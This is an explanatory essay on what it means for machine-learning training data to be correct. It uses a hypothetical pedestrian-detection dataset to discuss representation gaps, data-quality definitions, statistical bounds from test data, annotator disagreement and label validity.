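# What "correct" training data means when data only partly represents the real world

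## What does a dataset stand for, and what does it leave out?

In machine learning, engineers collect examples, attach to each one the answer they want, and run an algorithm that adjusts a program until its outputs mostly match those answers. They do not write out the program's rules themselves. Many spam filters, medical image readers and driver-assistance cameras are made this way. The collection of examples, called a dataset, defines much of what the program should do, as a written specification does in ordinary engineering. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe how algorithms in aviation now infer from data the intended behaviour that engineers used to specify and program. Anyone who vouches for such a system therefore also vouches for its data, and has to decide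 what "correct" could mean for data.

A hypothetical carmaker wants a camera behind the windscreen to detect pedestrians at crossings, so that the car can brake for them. Its engineers have 100,000 labelled street images. A label is the answer attached to an example, in this case a box around a person and the word "pedestrian". The engineers use 80,000 images as training data, from which an algorithm produces the detector, called a model. They keep the other 20,000 as test data, to measure how often the detector's output matches the labels on images not used in training. The distribution of the data is how often each condition appears in it, such as night, rain or the presence of children.

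The operating environment is the real conditions in which customers drive, whether or not anyone has described them. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the written description of the conditions in which the system should work. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through a real version of the carmaker's problem. Their ODD covered UK roads in daylight and variable weather, and they assumed for simplicity that people cross only at the crossing, although real pedestrians also cross elsewhere. An ODD can also leave out conditions by mistake. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft component for take-off with a specified top speed of Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. If nobody meant to exclude cargo aircraft, the missing requirement is discovered in operation.

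An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete assurance case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking demonstrator that runs only in a simulator. Even with a deliberately minimal operational design domain (ODD), the method used required 34 separate items of evidence, including the datasets.

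### From a street to a dataset

A woman pushes a bicycle over a crossing at dusk, in light rain. A man in a wheelchair waits at the kerb. A child stands behind a parked van with only her head and shoulders showing, and far down the road someone is approaching under an umbrella.

What a dataset contains depends first on where and when somebody chose to record. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, collected 53 hours of video from a moving vehicle in 31 cities of 12 European countries, by day and night and in all four seasons. This is broad for the field. The older Caltech pedestrian dataset, an established benchmark, comes from one city in dry daylight. Both datasets omit every street and hour that the car did not visit, and how often something appears in them reflects the driving schedule. If a carmaker's crew works weekday mornings, schoolchildren will be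 common in its data and people walking home from the pub will be rare. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this representation bias and distinguishes it from historical bias, a mismatch between the world as it is and the aims people have for the system, which remains even when sampling is perfect. For example, wheelchair users may avoid a crossing where the council never lowered the kerb, and then even a flawless record of it will not include them.

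The camera then turns light into numbers. Braun and colleagues recorded 16-bit colour images to capture the wide range of brightness at night and when a low sun shone into the lens. For the published benchmark, they compressed the images to 8 bits, with one setting for day and another for night. This reduced the number of levels from 65,536 to 256, which can erase a faint difference between a dark coat and a wet road, and labellers cannot recover it. Cameras can also add things that were not in the street, through a fly on the lens or a crack in it, and developers need examples of both. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) classes the fly as part of the operating environment and the cracked lens as a failure of the system.

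Braun and colleagues kept every 80th frame from 53 hours of video shot at 20 frames a second. This reduced nearly four million frames to about 47,300 images, one every four seconds. A fixed interval prevents anyone from picking the nicest images, but it loses motion. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers some 55 metres in four seconds, enough to pass a whole crossing between two kept frames. When the car waits at a red light, the same people appear in several images. Caltech is an extreme case of repetition, with 289,395 pedestrian annotations of about 2,300 different people, according to Braun and colleagues.

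The people who build a dataset also choose its categories, and their choices differ a good deal. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, CityPersons sorts people into pedestrians, riders, sitting persons and persons in unusual postures, while LLVIP puts everyone, including riders and passengers, into the single class "person". Braun and colleagues use pedestrians and riders, and count wheelchairs among the vehicles that riders use, so the man at the kerb is a rider in their dataset. If the carmaker borrowed their images and trained only on the class "pedestrian", training could push the detector towards treating him as background, even though every label was correct under the dataset's rules. The woman with the bicycle raises a similar difficulty. Ashmore and colleagues ask whether a person walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian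 or a cyclist, and observe that the ambiguity is sometimes unimportant and sometimes critical. The carmaker cares about whom the car might hit, and the category is a proxy for that. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* calls the errors that proxies introduce measurement bias.

Annotators then draw a box around each person. In EuroCity Persons, they estimated the full extent of people who were partly hidden, so part of the box around the child mostly hidden by a van would be a guess. They put people less than 20 pixels tall into "ignore" regions, which do not count in the scoring. The dataset has about 95,500 ignore regions of all kinds, in addition to its 238,200 labelled people, and the figure under the umbrella may well end up in one. Annotators also overlook people and draw loose boxes. Gauerhof and colleagues wanted boxes no more than 10% larger than the smallest one that holds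 the whole person. They could not confirm that JAAD, the public collection of driving videos they used, met this limit, because its makers had published little about how they checked the boxes.

In the last step, cleaning, engineers resize images, delete corrupt files and drop examples they consider unusable. It is dangerous to drop an example because it is too hard to recognise. The usual evaluation on Caltech keeps only unobstructed pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. In the tests by Gauerhof and colleagues, the log-average miss rate (the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates) was about 7% for unobstructed people 200 to 400 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The 50-pixel cut-off removes even smaller pedestrians, for whom one would expect the worst results. Cleaning can also introduce errors. Kaakai and colleagues describe data points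 that fall inside the ODD only because somebody mixed up units, and that are hard to catch because they look ordinary.

When Gauerhof and colleagues compared the JAAD dataset with what a detector for UK crossings would need, they found no UK locations, no fog, no umbrellas and no people with disabilities. Most of the pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres, the distance at which their car has to decide whether to stop. These gaps don't mean that JAAD's makers did a bad job, since they had recorded in North America and Eastern Europe for their own research.

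### Smith, Ladkin and the rising moon

The problem of failing to account for part of the real world is older than machine learning. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the radars "worked up to every specification", but the echoes, which returned after 2.6 seconds from 240,000 miles away, looked on the screens just like those from much nearer missiles. McManus (1996), in *BMEWS*, a technician's account of the site, says instead that the angles and speeds did not fit a real threat, but the volume of echoes swamped the computers. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, points out that accounts also differ on how much panic there was. Wright and McManus agree that the designers had apparently not thought of the moon.

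*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) criticizes program verification, the branch of computer science that sets out to prove programs correct. Smith observes that anyone who designs a computer system first forms a model of the problem. By "model" he means a simplified conception of the world, not a trained machine-learning model. Traffic lights, for instance, rest on a model in which vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so cyclists wait a long time at some of them. Designers use the model's terms to write both the specification, which states what the program should achieve, and the program itself. A proof of correctness then shows that whatever obeys the program will satisfy the specification.

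Smith would rather call that "relative consistency". Suppose the specification requires two numbers whose product is C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably satisfies it but is useless. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, when the author wanted 2 and 7. The author can fix this specification after seeing the output. The deeper difficulty is that the program acts on real intersections and real patients, while the proof covers only the model. Logic has an exact theory of how programs relate to models, but Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of how models relate to the world. A proof for the 1960 system would have succeeded even with the moon missing from both the program and the specification. Simulation doesn't help much either, because a simulator runs on the same kind of model. Decades later, Borg and colleagues found a mild form of this problem in simulated training images, which particularly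 limit the validity of the negative examples, the scenes in which the system should not react.

Peter Ladkin, who analyses aircraft accidents and computer failures, thought that Smith had claimed far too much. In *Limiting Program Verification*, he distinguishes facsimiles from abstractions, which Smith treats as the same. A scale aeroplane in a wind tunnel is a facsimile, a distinct object that resembles the real one in some respects. The number five, applied to a bowl of five oranges, is an abstraction, and a true one. A statement can leave things out and still be true, since a jacket is red whether or not anyone mentions its pockets. Some requirements, such as computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers, can be written directly in logic without a facsimile, and a proof against them is as good as any proof in mathematics. Ladkin also borrows an argument from Bishop Berkeley. If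 people could reach the world only through facsimiles, they could never tell whether a facsimile resembled anything. Since they evidently can, they have some direct access to the world, and could at least sometimes write the specification from that.

This objection to Smith's universal claim seems right, and Smith half grants the exception for mathematics. But it is much weaker for the cases that worried Smith. Ladkin concedes that there may be no precise way to establish that the missile-warning system, or a machine that doses patients with drugs, does what its users intend. Pedestrian detection is a similar case, because nobody can write down, as a condition on pixel values, what makes a patch of an image a pedestrian. If anybody could, the carmaker would have little reason to train a detector. The point about harmless omission also holds better for descriptions than for inferences. "There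 is a strong echo above the horizon" stays true with the moon left out, but "A strong echo above the horizon is a missile" is false because the echo can come from the moon. Ladkin could fairly answer that the second statement was a false requirement, but the proof would not have shown that it was false.

### The dataset in the model's place

In a learned system, the dataset takes the place of Smith's model. Ashmore and colleagues write that the data "encode the requirements" for what the system should do. Training fits the detector to one part of the dataset and testing compares it with another part, so neither step checks the detector against the world outside the dataset. If the carmaker's crew never filmed a wheelchair user, none will appear among the 80,000 training images or the 20,000 test images, and the test score will not reflect how well the detector recognizes wheelchair users.

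Omissions are harder to notice in a dataset than in a written specification. A sceptical reader of a specification might ask why it doesn't mention the moon, but it is hard to see what is missing from a folder of 100,000 images. On the other hand, the images came from real streets, so they include puddles, reflections and odd hats that no designer would have thought to write down. They are also a sample, so sampling theory gives a partial answer to Smith, but it works only if the test cases are drawn almost at random from the operating environment.

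Suppose the detector fails on any one case with an unknown probability p, and gets through n independent cases without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely the clean run, so one can look for the value of p at which it would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence np ≈ 3, and

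p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n cases produces no failures, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate p at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and recommends it for n above 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 0.1 and the exact bound is 0.095. For the carmaker, 20,000 test images without a miss would bound the failure rate at 0.00015, or about one in 6,700. The true rate may be far lower, but showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take three million cases without a failure.

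*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of the rule's bounds compounds their pessimism. If the carmaker splits its test images evenly into day and night, each half gives a bound of 3/10,000. Averaging the two gives 3/10,000 again, which is twice the bound from the undivided set.

Lack of independence has a larger effect, in the opposite direction. If a detector made no mistakes on Caltech's 289,395 annotations, counting every annotation as a trial would give a bound of about one in 96,000. But if failures depend on the person, so that a detector that misses someone in a dark raincoat in one frame tends to miss them in the next, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of people, 2,300, and the bound is about one in 770. The rule also assumes that the engineers can recognise a failure. If the annotator overlooked a child behind a van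 and the detector also missed her, the test counts that image as a success.

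## What can it mean to call data correct?

If an annotator overlooks a child behind a van, the label is wrong on any definition. It is harder to say whether EuroCity Persons is correct to count the man in the wheelchair as a rider, because researchers have not agreed on what "correct" means. Wand and Wang (1994), in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, complained that earlier writers treated accuracy as a synonym for correctness, which defines neither. Their table of the data qualities cited most often in the literature had 26 entries. Matoni, Kesper and Taentzer (2025) still found that definitions of data quality vary widely in which qualities they include and how they define each one.

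### Data as a representation

Wand and Wang had business databases in mind. They start from the idea that a database represents some part of the world, such as a firm's customers. That part of the world can be in many different states, and so can the database. Call the set of possible real states R and the set of permitted data states D. Recording the world then means mapping states in R to states in D. Wand and Wang call a representation proper if it meets two conditions:

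- Every state in R maps to at least one state in D.
- No two different states in R map to the same state in D.

Someone who sees only the data can then work out the state of the world behind them. Several data states may represent the same real state, because a reader can still infer that state from any of them.

A design is incomplete if some real state has no data state, as when a customer database cannot store an address outside the United States. It is ambiguous if several real states share a data state, as when a form has one field for a phone number and doesn't indicate whether it is a home or office number. D may also contain meaningless states, which correspond to nothing real and are harmless unless somebody enters one by mistake. Wand and Wang use the word "incorrect" only for cases where somebody enters a state that is meaningful but wrong.

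Suppose the carmaker's labelling tool accepts boxes at least 20 pixels tall, with the classes "pedestrian", "rider" and "vehicle". The tool is incomplete because annotators can't record the distant figure under the umbrella, who is too small to box. It is ambiguous because it labels both cyclists and wheelchair users as riders. A box of negative width would be meaningless, and a "pedestrian" box around a litter bin would be incorrect. These distinctions are useful because the faults need different repairs. More careful annotators can't separate wheelchair users from cyclists until the designers add a class. The designers can also add a rule that rejects negative widths.

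Incorrect entries are the hardest to catch because they look like correct ones. Wand and Wang suggest adding meaningless states on purpose, so that an error is more likely to produce one. A check digit at the end of a customer number does this. If only one digit string in ten is valid, a rule that rejects the rest will catch about 90% of random errors. The carmaker could ask annotators to record each person's rough distance as well as draw the box. A box 300 pixels tall marked "80 metres" would then reveal a mistake in either the box or the distance.

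Errors can also arise when records that are each correct are updated at different times. Wand and Wang describe an investment firm whose system registers a purchase in one market before the matching sale in another, so the firm briefly appears to be over a limit that its traders cannot exceed. Similarly, if the carmaker tags images from a weather log that updates every hour, an image taken in a downpour at ten past the hour may be tagged "dry".

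The images themselves cannot satisfy the rule that different states of the world must not share a data state. A van with a child completely hidden behind it gives the same picture as a van with empty pavement behind it. Compression makes this worse by merging different levels of brightness. A camera dataset can therefore be a proper representation only of a coarser world, such as one made up of visible people and objects, which somebody has to choose.

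Wand and Wang leave the choice to the user. R contains the states of the world as the user perceives it, and they exclude cases in which the user perceives it wrongly. Their theory therefore doesn't cover an annotator who mistakes a crouching child for a litter bin and labels it as one, or the rising moon at Thule, and it doesn't address the gap that worried Smith. They also set aside the purpose of the data and assume that the requirements capture what the users truly want. These exclusions let their definitions apply equally to a bank and a hospital.

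Wand and Wang's theory doesn't fully apply to machine learning. A customer database is supposed to hold the current state of the business, whereas a training set is a collection of past states, and its value depends on which states it contains and how often each appears. Completeness in their sense only requires the ability to represent every state, so a set of 100,000 images with no wheelchair users would count as complete as long as the labeling tool had a class for them.

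Haug (2024), in *Intrinsic data quality dimensions*, challenges some of the assumptions behind the scheme and proposes three basic qualities (accuracy, completeness and conciseness) and six deficiencies (inaccuracy, incorrectness, meaninglessness, incompleteness, absence and redundancy). A case study supports the list of deficiencies. The list omits ambiguity, which seems a loss for the wheelchair example, but redundancy is a useful addition. Wand and Wang had deliberately left out cases where several data states represent one real state, because they thought any confusion would come from the reader's cognition, which designers do not control. Test data can have a related kind of redundancy that does not depend on readers, such as Caltech's repeated annotations of the same people.

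### Good enough for what?

Two years after the database paper, Wang and Strong (1996) took a different approach in *Beyond accuracy*. They defined high-quality data as data that are fit for use by the people who use them, and then asked such people what they cared about. In a first survey, 25 people from industry and 112 business students with work experience listed 179 attributes. In a second, 355 business-school graduates rated the importance of 118 attributes. Wang and Strong used factor analysis, which groups items according to patterns in the ratings, to reduce these to 20 dimensions. Thirty more people then sorted the dimensions into groups. The final framework had 15 dimensions in four categories: whether data are good in their own right, whether they suit the task, whether people can interpret them and whether people can access them.

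The respondents rated accuracy most important. Wang and Strong had expected completeness to belong with accuracy, but only four of the 18 people in the first round of sorting put it there, while twelve put it with relevance to the task. On this view, nobody can tell whether a dataset is complete without knowing what it is for. This seems right for the carmaker, because images without wheelchair users might be complete for a system that reads motorway signs but have a serious gap for one that monitors crossings.

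However, a survey of business graduates can't settle what makes data correct. The respondents rated words that came without definitions, and Wang and Strong concede that no fundamental principle can prove their list right or complete. The respondents also counted reputation among the qualities that data have in their own right, though a famous dataset can be unsuitable for British crossings. Letting only the users judge the data also leaves out the people who step onto the crossing. They don't use the images, but they are the ones who get hurt if the carmaker's engineers, who do use them, are too easily satisfied.

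Philosophers of science have defined fitness more precisely. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, accept that data represent the world but argue that people should judge data by whether they serve a particular purpose. Their main example is a rain gauge that reads 35 millimetres. Wind has kept some of the rain out, so the reading is too low, but it still shows that more than 10 millimetres fell. They call data adequate for a purpose, in a given instance, if using the data would achieve that purpose or would be very likely to. Adequacy therefore depends on the user and the method as well as on the data. If a year's readings give a total that is 8% off, a meteorologist who needs the annual rainfall to within 10% can use that total as it is. To estimate it to within 5%, she would also need wind records and a reliable equation to correct for the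 lost rain.

The heights of the carmaker's boxes are a similar case. A person's height in an image is inversely proportional to their distance, so engineers can estimate the distance from the height of the box. If annotators draw every box 10% too tall and the detector learns to do the same, a person 50 metres away will appear to be at 50/1.1, or about 45 metres. This doesn't affect a council's count of people using the crossing, but it does affect when a car brakes, although here the car would brake early. Engineers who know about the 10% can divide it out, as the meteorologist corrects for wind, but they can't if each annotator errs by a different and unknown amount.

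Bokulich and Parker are surely right that a misrepresentation can be harmless, but their definition is awkward for anyone writing an assurance case. If data are adequate when training on them would produce a safe detector, the carmaker cannot first establish that the data are adequate and then offer that as evidence that the detector is safe, because the two claims are nearly the same. The carmaker needs properties that engineers can check in advance. Bokulich and Parker warn that knowing the purpose is often not enough to identify these properties, because they also depend on the method. But they expect data with high accuracy, precision and resolution to serve a broad range of purposes, which is a good reason to care about such qualities even when future uses are unknown.

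The future uses of data are often unknown. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) replies to Bokulich and Parker with a case from microbiome bioinformatics. It argues that adequacy can fail as a test when one group generates the data and another uses them. The JAAD driving videos seem to be this kind of case, since their makers did not record them with a detector for UK crossings in mind.

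### True as a record, wrong as a requirement

Developers also use training data to specify behaviour. In conventional safety-related software, engineers break high-level requirements, which state what the program should achieve, into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. Nobody writes low-level requirements for the behaviour of a learned component. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue that the training data are an abstract form of low-level requirements and need the same kind of checks.

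They therefore go through seven checks that DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, applies to low-level requirements, and derive nine areas in which developers need confidence in their training data. The data should relate to the intent of the high-level requirements, contain no bias, be sufficient, be syntactically and semantically correct, cover normal and abnormal conditions, be self-consistent, conform to standards, suit the computer the system will run on, and be verifiable.

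Banks and Ashmore invent the example of a drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground, using accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor. A very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce much the same readings as flight, because stray reflections distort the altimeter reading and the accelerometers register very little. The two records may both be accurate, but they require different outputs for similar inputs. Relabelling would not solve this, and the engineers may have to add a sensor. Banks and Ashmore also want examples in which the altimeter is stuck at 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. Real examples may be dangerous to collect, so developers would probably have to generate them artificially. Such data can correctly specify what the system should do even though it doesn't record a real event.

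Data can also record exactly what happened and be wrong as a requirement. Suppose the carmaker wants its car to learn from human drivers when to yield. It records 1,000 encounters in which a pedestrian has just stepped onto a crossing. In 700 of them the driver yields, and in the other 300 the driver carries on. Every record is accurate. The engineers train a model to output q, the probability of yielding, with a common penalty: −ln q for each encounter in which the driver yielded and −ln(1 − q) for each one in which the driver did not. If the model has nothing else to go on, its average penalty is

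−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the penalty is smallest at q = 0.7. A car that yields with this probability will fail to yield to three pedestrians in ten. The engineers could make it always choose the more likely action, but whether that is safer depends on which circumstances the model can distinguish. If 60% of the recorded drivers did not yield when it was dark and raining, the car will never yield in those conditions.

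If the car must always yield, the right label for all 1,000 encounters is "yield", but 300 of those labels misdescribe what the driver did. No single set of labels can be correct in both senses. The carmaker could keep one column for what the driver did and another for what the car should do, and train on the second. This conflict is usually harder to notice in pedestrian detection because the desired output, "there is a person here", also describes the scene. It comes up again with the man in the wheelchair, since "rider" may describe him fairly but be the wrong output to train the car to produce.

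Banks and Ashmore suggest that their nine areas are necessary, though not sufficient. Their argument for necessity is weak. Each of the seven traditional checks corresponds to at least one of the nine areas, but this shows only that the areas cover the checks, not that every area is needed. Freedom from bias, for instance, corresponds to a single traditional check, algorithmic correctness, and two other areas also correspond to that check. The list would therefore still cover everything in the aviation standard if bias were deleted. Few people would want to delete it, but the reason for keeping it has to come from what is known about learning from data.

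### Properties for safety engineers

Ashmore and colleagues reduced the demands on data to four properties. Relevant data match the behaviour the system needs where it will operate, so German road signs are not relevant to a system for British roads. Complete data contain suitable distributions and combinations of features. A set of animal photographs is incomplete if the background predicts which animal is shown. Balanced data have a suitable spread of examples across classes and other features. Accurate data are free of problems such as sensor errors and wrong labels. They treat relevance as part of validation, which asks whether a system meets its users' needs, and the other three as part of verification, which compares a product with its stated requirements.

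Balance and completeness can conflict. If one crossing scene in 1,000 includes a wheelchair user, 80,000 training images in realistic proportions will contain only 80 such scenes. Engineers who think this is too few can repeat those images or collect more, but the dataset will then exaggerate how common wheelchair users are. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson explain that balance treats the dataset as an abstract object for a generic learning algorithm, while completeness concerns how the dataset relates to the place where people will use the system. *Sufficiency of training data*, a short guide for developers, applies the same four properties to verification data. The exaggeration is a problem there because the average score on artificially balanced images is not the score to expect on the street.

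Relevance also covers data leakage, which occurs when training data contain information that the system will not have in use. Comparing each record with the world would not reveal this fault. Ashmore and colleagues mention patient identifiers that happen to be distinctive for people already diagnosed. The carmaker's camera might similarly print a small mark in the corner of the frame whenever the crew presses a button to log a pedestrian. The detector could then learn to look for the mark, even if every image and label were right. For accuracy, by contrast, Ashmore and colleagues found relatively few methods. They suspect that this is because researchers tend to work with ready-made datasets, which makes it easy to neglect how the data were collected and checked.

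The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for engineers and regulators, gives a much longer list in its *Data Safety Guidance* (version 4.0, February 2026). It names 24 properties whose loss could create a hazard. Whether a property is lost depends on the intended use, since data that are timely for one purpose may be stale for another. The list separates integrity from fidelity, which is how well data match the real thing they describe. The carmaker can test integrity with a checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. If the checksum is the same before training as it was when the annotator finished, almost certainly nobody has altered the labels. But this test would not detect a fidelity error, such as a "pedestrian" box that the annotator drew around a litter bin.

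The guidance partly mixes the two ideas. Its main table describes data with integrity as "correct, true and unaltered", but a box around a litter bin is unaltered and not true. One of the glossary's several definitions of integrity, from an aviation standard, covers only whether anyone has corrupted or changed the data since their original entry. Accuracy also has two meanings. The main table defines it as sufficient detail for the intended use, and the glossary defines it as closeness to a true value. A blurred photograph could fail to meet the first definition, and a misreported distance could fail to meet the second, so an engineer who certifies accuracy under this guidance should state which one applies.

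A footnote in the guidance also illustrates a limit of error-detecting codes, including Wand and Wang's check digits. A failed transceiver filled a data link between safety-critical systems with random noise. The receivers checked each message, but their designers had expected only occasional errors, and several apparently valid messages got through every second, with potentially lethal results. A 16-bit check, for example, accepts about one random message in 65,536. This protects very well against occasional errors, but if 200,000 random messages arrived every second, about three would pass each second. Automatic checks on labels have the same weakness if the labelling tool starts to produce errors in bulk.

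An engineer who writes "the training data are correct" in an assurance case needs to add what the data were compared with, because each comparison leaves different errors undetected.

| Definition | What to check | Against what | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wand and Wang: proper representation | Whether every real state has a data state, and every data state leads back to the right real state | The world as the user perceives it | A child whom the annotator took for a litter bin; a total lack of wheelchair users, if the format has a class for them |
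| Wang and Strong: fitness for use | Qualities that users consider important | The users' tasks and judgement | Gaps that no user notices; harm to people who never use the data |
| Bokulich and Parker: adequacy for purpose | Whether using the data would achieve the aim | One purpose, with a particular user, method and set of circumstances | Loose boxes that are harmless when counting people but not when another team uses them to estimate distance |
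| Banks and Ashmore: data as requirements | Nine areas, including intent, bias and self-consistency | The high-level requirements and software standards | Anything that the high-level requirements omit or get wrong |
| Ashmore and colleagues: four properties | Relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy | The intended operating conditions and, for balance, the needs of the learning algorithm | Conditions that nobody thought to include among the intended ones |
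| Safety-Critical Systems Club: integrity, in the narrow sense | Whether anyone has altered or corrupted the data | The data as first entered | Labels that were wrong from the start |
| Safety-Critical Systems Club: fidelity | How well the data match what they describe | The real person, object or event | True records of drivers who fail to yield; people and places that nobody recorded |

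## When is a label right?

A reviewer at the carmaker opens three images. In the first, an annotator has drawn a "pedestrian" box around a litter bin, a mistake the annotator corrects as soon as she sees the image again. In the second, two experienced annotators can't agree, even after discussing it, whether a dim shape behind the glass of a bus shelter is a person or a reflection. In the third, everyone agrees on the label "rider" for a man in a wheelchair because the labelling rules require it, but the carmaker wanted the labels to show whom the car might hit.

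More careful annotation would fix only the litter bin label, so it is misleading to call all of these problems label noise, as engineers often do. The litter bin label is a slip that the annotator would correct on review. The bus shelter is a real disagreement, in which competent people give different answers and stand by them. The "rider" label measures the wrong construct, meaning something other than what it is meant to measure, so more careful annotators would only apply it more consistently.

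### Telling slips from disagreements

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, reserves the word "error" for things like lapses of attention, and uses "human label variation" for differences that remain when people give their best judgement. Telling the two apart in a given dataset is harder. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to do it by asking the annotators. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence is true, false or neither, assuming that another sentence is true. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a short explanation for every label they chose, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each of them judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by an explanation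 for it.

The annotators upheld 89% of their own explanations. Removing the rest lowered the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised a standard agreement score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, from 0.35 to 0.50. Slips therefore accounted for part of the variation, but much of it remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their pairs from a collection already known for divided answers, so the 1.50 is not typical of language data. Self-review is also an imperfect test. One text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to judge whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered "false" and later withdrew that answer, although two of the other three found the explanation for it sensible. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions can also uphold the same mistake a month later.

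Most datasets have only one label for each item, so nobody can run this test on them. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares the original labels in a dataset of pictures paired with sentences with the majority of five new annotations. The majority agreed with 83% of the "contradiction" labels, 71% of the "neutral" labels and 69% of the "entailment" labels, which mean that the picture supports the sentence. The other labels could be mistakes or could come from pictures that people disagree about, and these percentages don't distinguish the two.

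Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement and split its error into parts. In their basic model, the label Y that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true value, β_j is error due to the item, ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency and σ_ijt is the noise of the moment. Take the height of a box. The person is 200 pixels tall, but rain has blurred her feet and everyone draws the box 12 pixels too tall. One annotator habitually leaves another 6 pixels of margin, and this time his hand slips by 3, so he records 221. If the carmaker averages over many annotators, generous margins may cancel against tight ones, and slips of the hand against each other. The 12 pixels stay, because everyone shares them. When Chew and colleagues applied an extended version to the VariErr answers,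 they found evidence for all of these components.

Missing labels can also be mistaken for disagreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) examines an emotion-labelling project in which one annotator gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of the apparent disagreement came from the blanks. Pedestrian datasets are particularly prone to this because an area without a box can mean either that nobody is there or that the annotator never looked at it.

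### What agreement can show

Developers usually report how often annotators agree, corrected for chance agreement. The best-known measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa. Suppose Ann and Ben each check 1,000 patches cut from the carmaker's images.

| | Ben: pedestrian | Ben: no pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: pedestrian | 40 | 30 |
| Ann: no pedestrian | 30 | 900 |

They agree on 940 patches, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.94. But each says "pedestrian" only 7% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87 of the patches. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieve:

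κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

The lower figure is less misleading here. They agreed on 40 of the 100 patches in which at least one of them saw a pedestrian.

A high kappa would show that Ann and Ben apply the same standard, but that standard could still be bad. If the carmaker told both of them to treat anyone behind glass as background, kappa would probably rise, and people waiting in glass bus shelters would be labelled as background. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) gives a real case from language processing. A sentence said that Monica Lewinsky had come "here" to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. Under the guidelines, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static and therefore mark her as located in the capital, though on one clear reading she had left it. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines removed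 disagreement without improving quality.

Annotators can also agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose Ann and Ben each overlook one in ten partly hidden children. If their mistakes are independent, they will both overlook the same child only once in a hundred. But if they overlook children because a van hides all but an elbow, they may both miss nearly every such child, and each shared miss will count as agreement.

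### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. Measurements are reliable if similar inputs give similar results. The paper cites a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a change that is hard to believe of any teacher. Measurements are valid if they capture what they are meant to measure, which the paper treats as a matter of degree. Labelling every wheelchair user as a rider is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid measure of whom the car might have to brake for.

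They divide validity into seven aspects. If the construct is "someone the car might have to brake for", the carmaker could check them as follows.

| Aspect | Question | A check on the "pedestrian" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Leaf through a few hundred boxes |
| Content | Do they cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Look for wheelchair users, and for posters |
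| Convergent | Do they match other measures already known to be valid? | Compare them with a careful count made at the kerb |
| Discriminant | Do they pick up something else? | See whether annotators box people mainly under street lamps |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that played no part in the labelling? | See whether boxed people later step into the road more often than other figures |
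| Hypothesis | Do they support what people already know about the construct? | Expect more children near schools in the afternoon |
| Consequential | What happens when somebody uses them? | See for whom the car brakes late |

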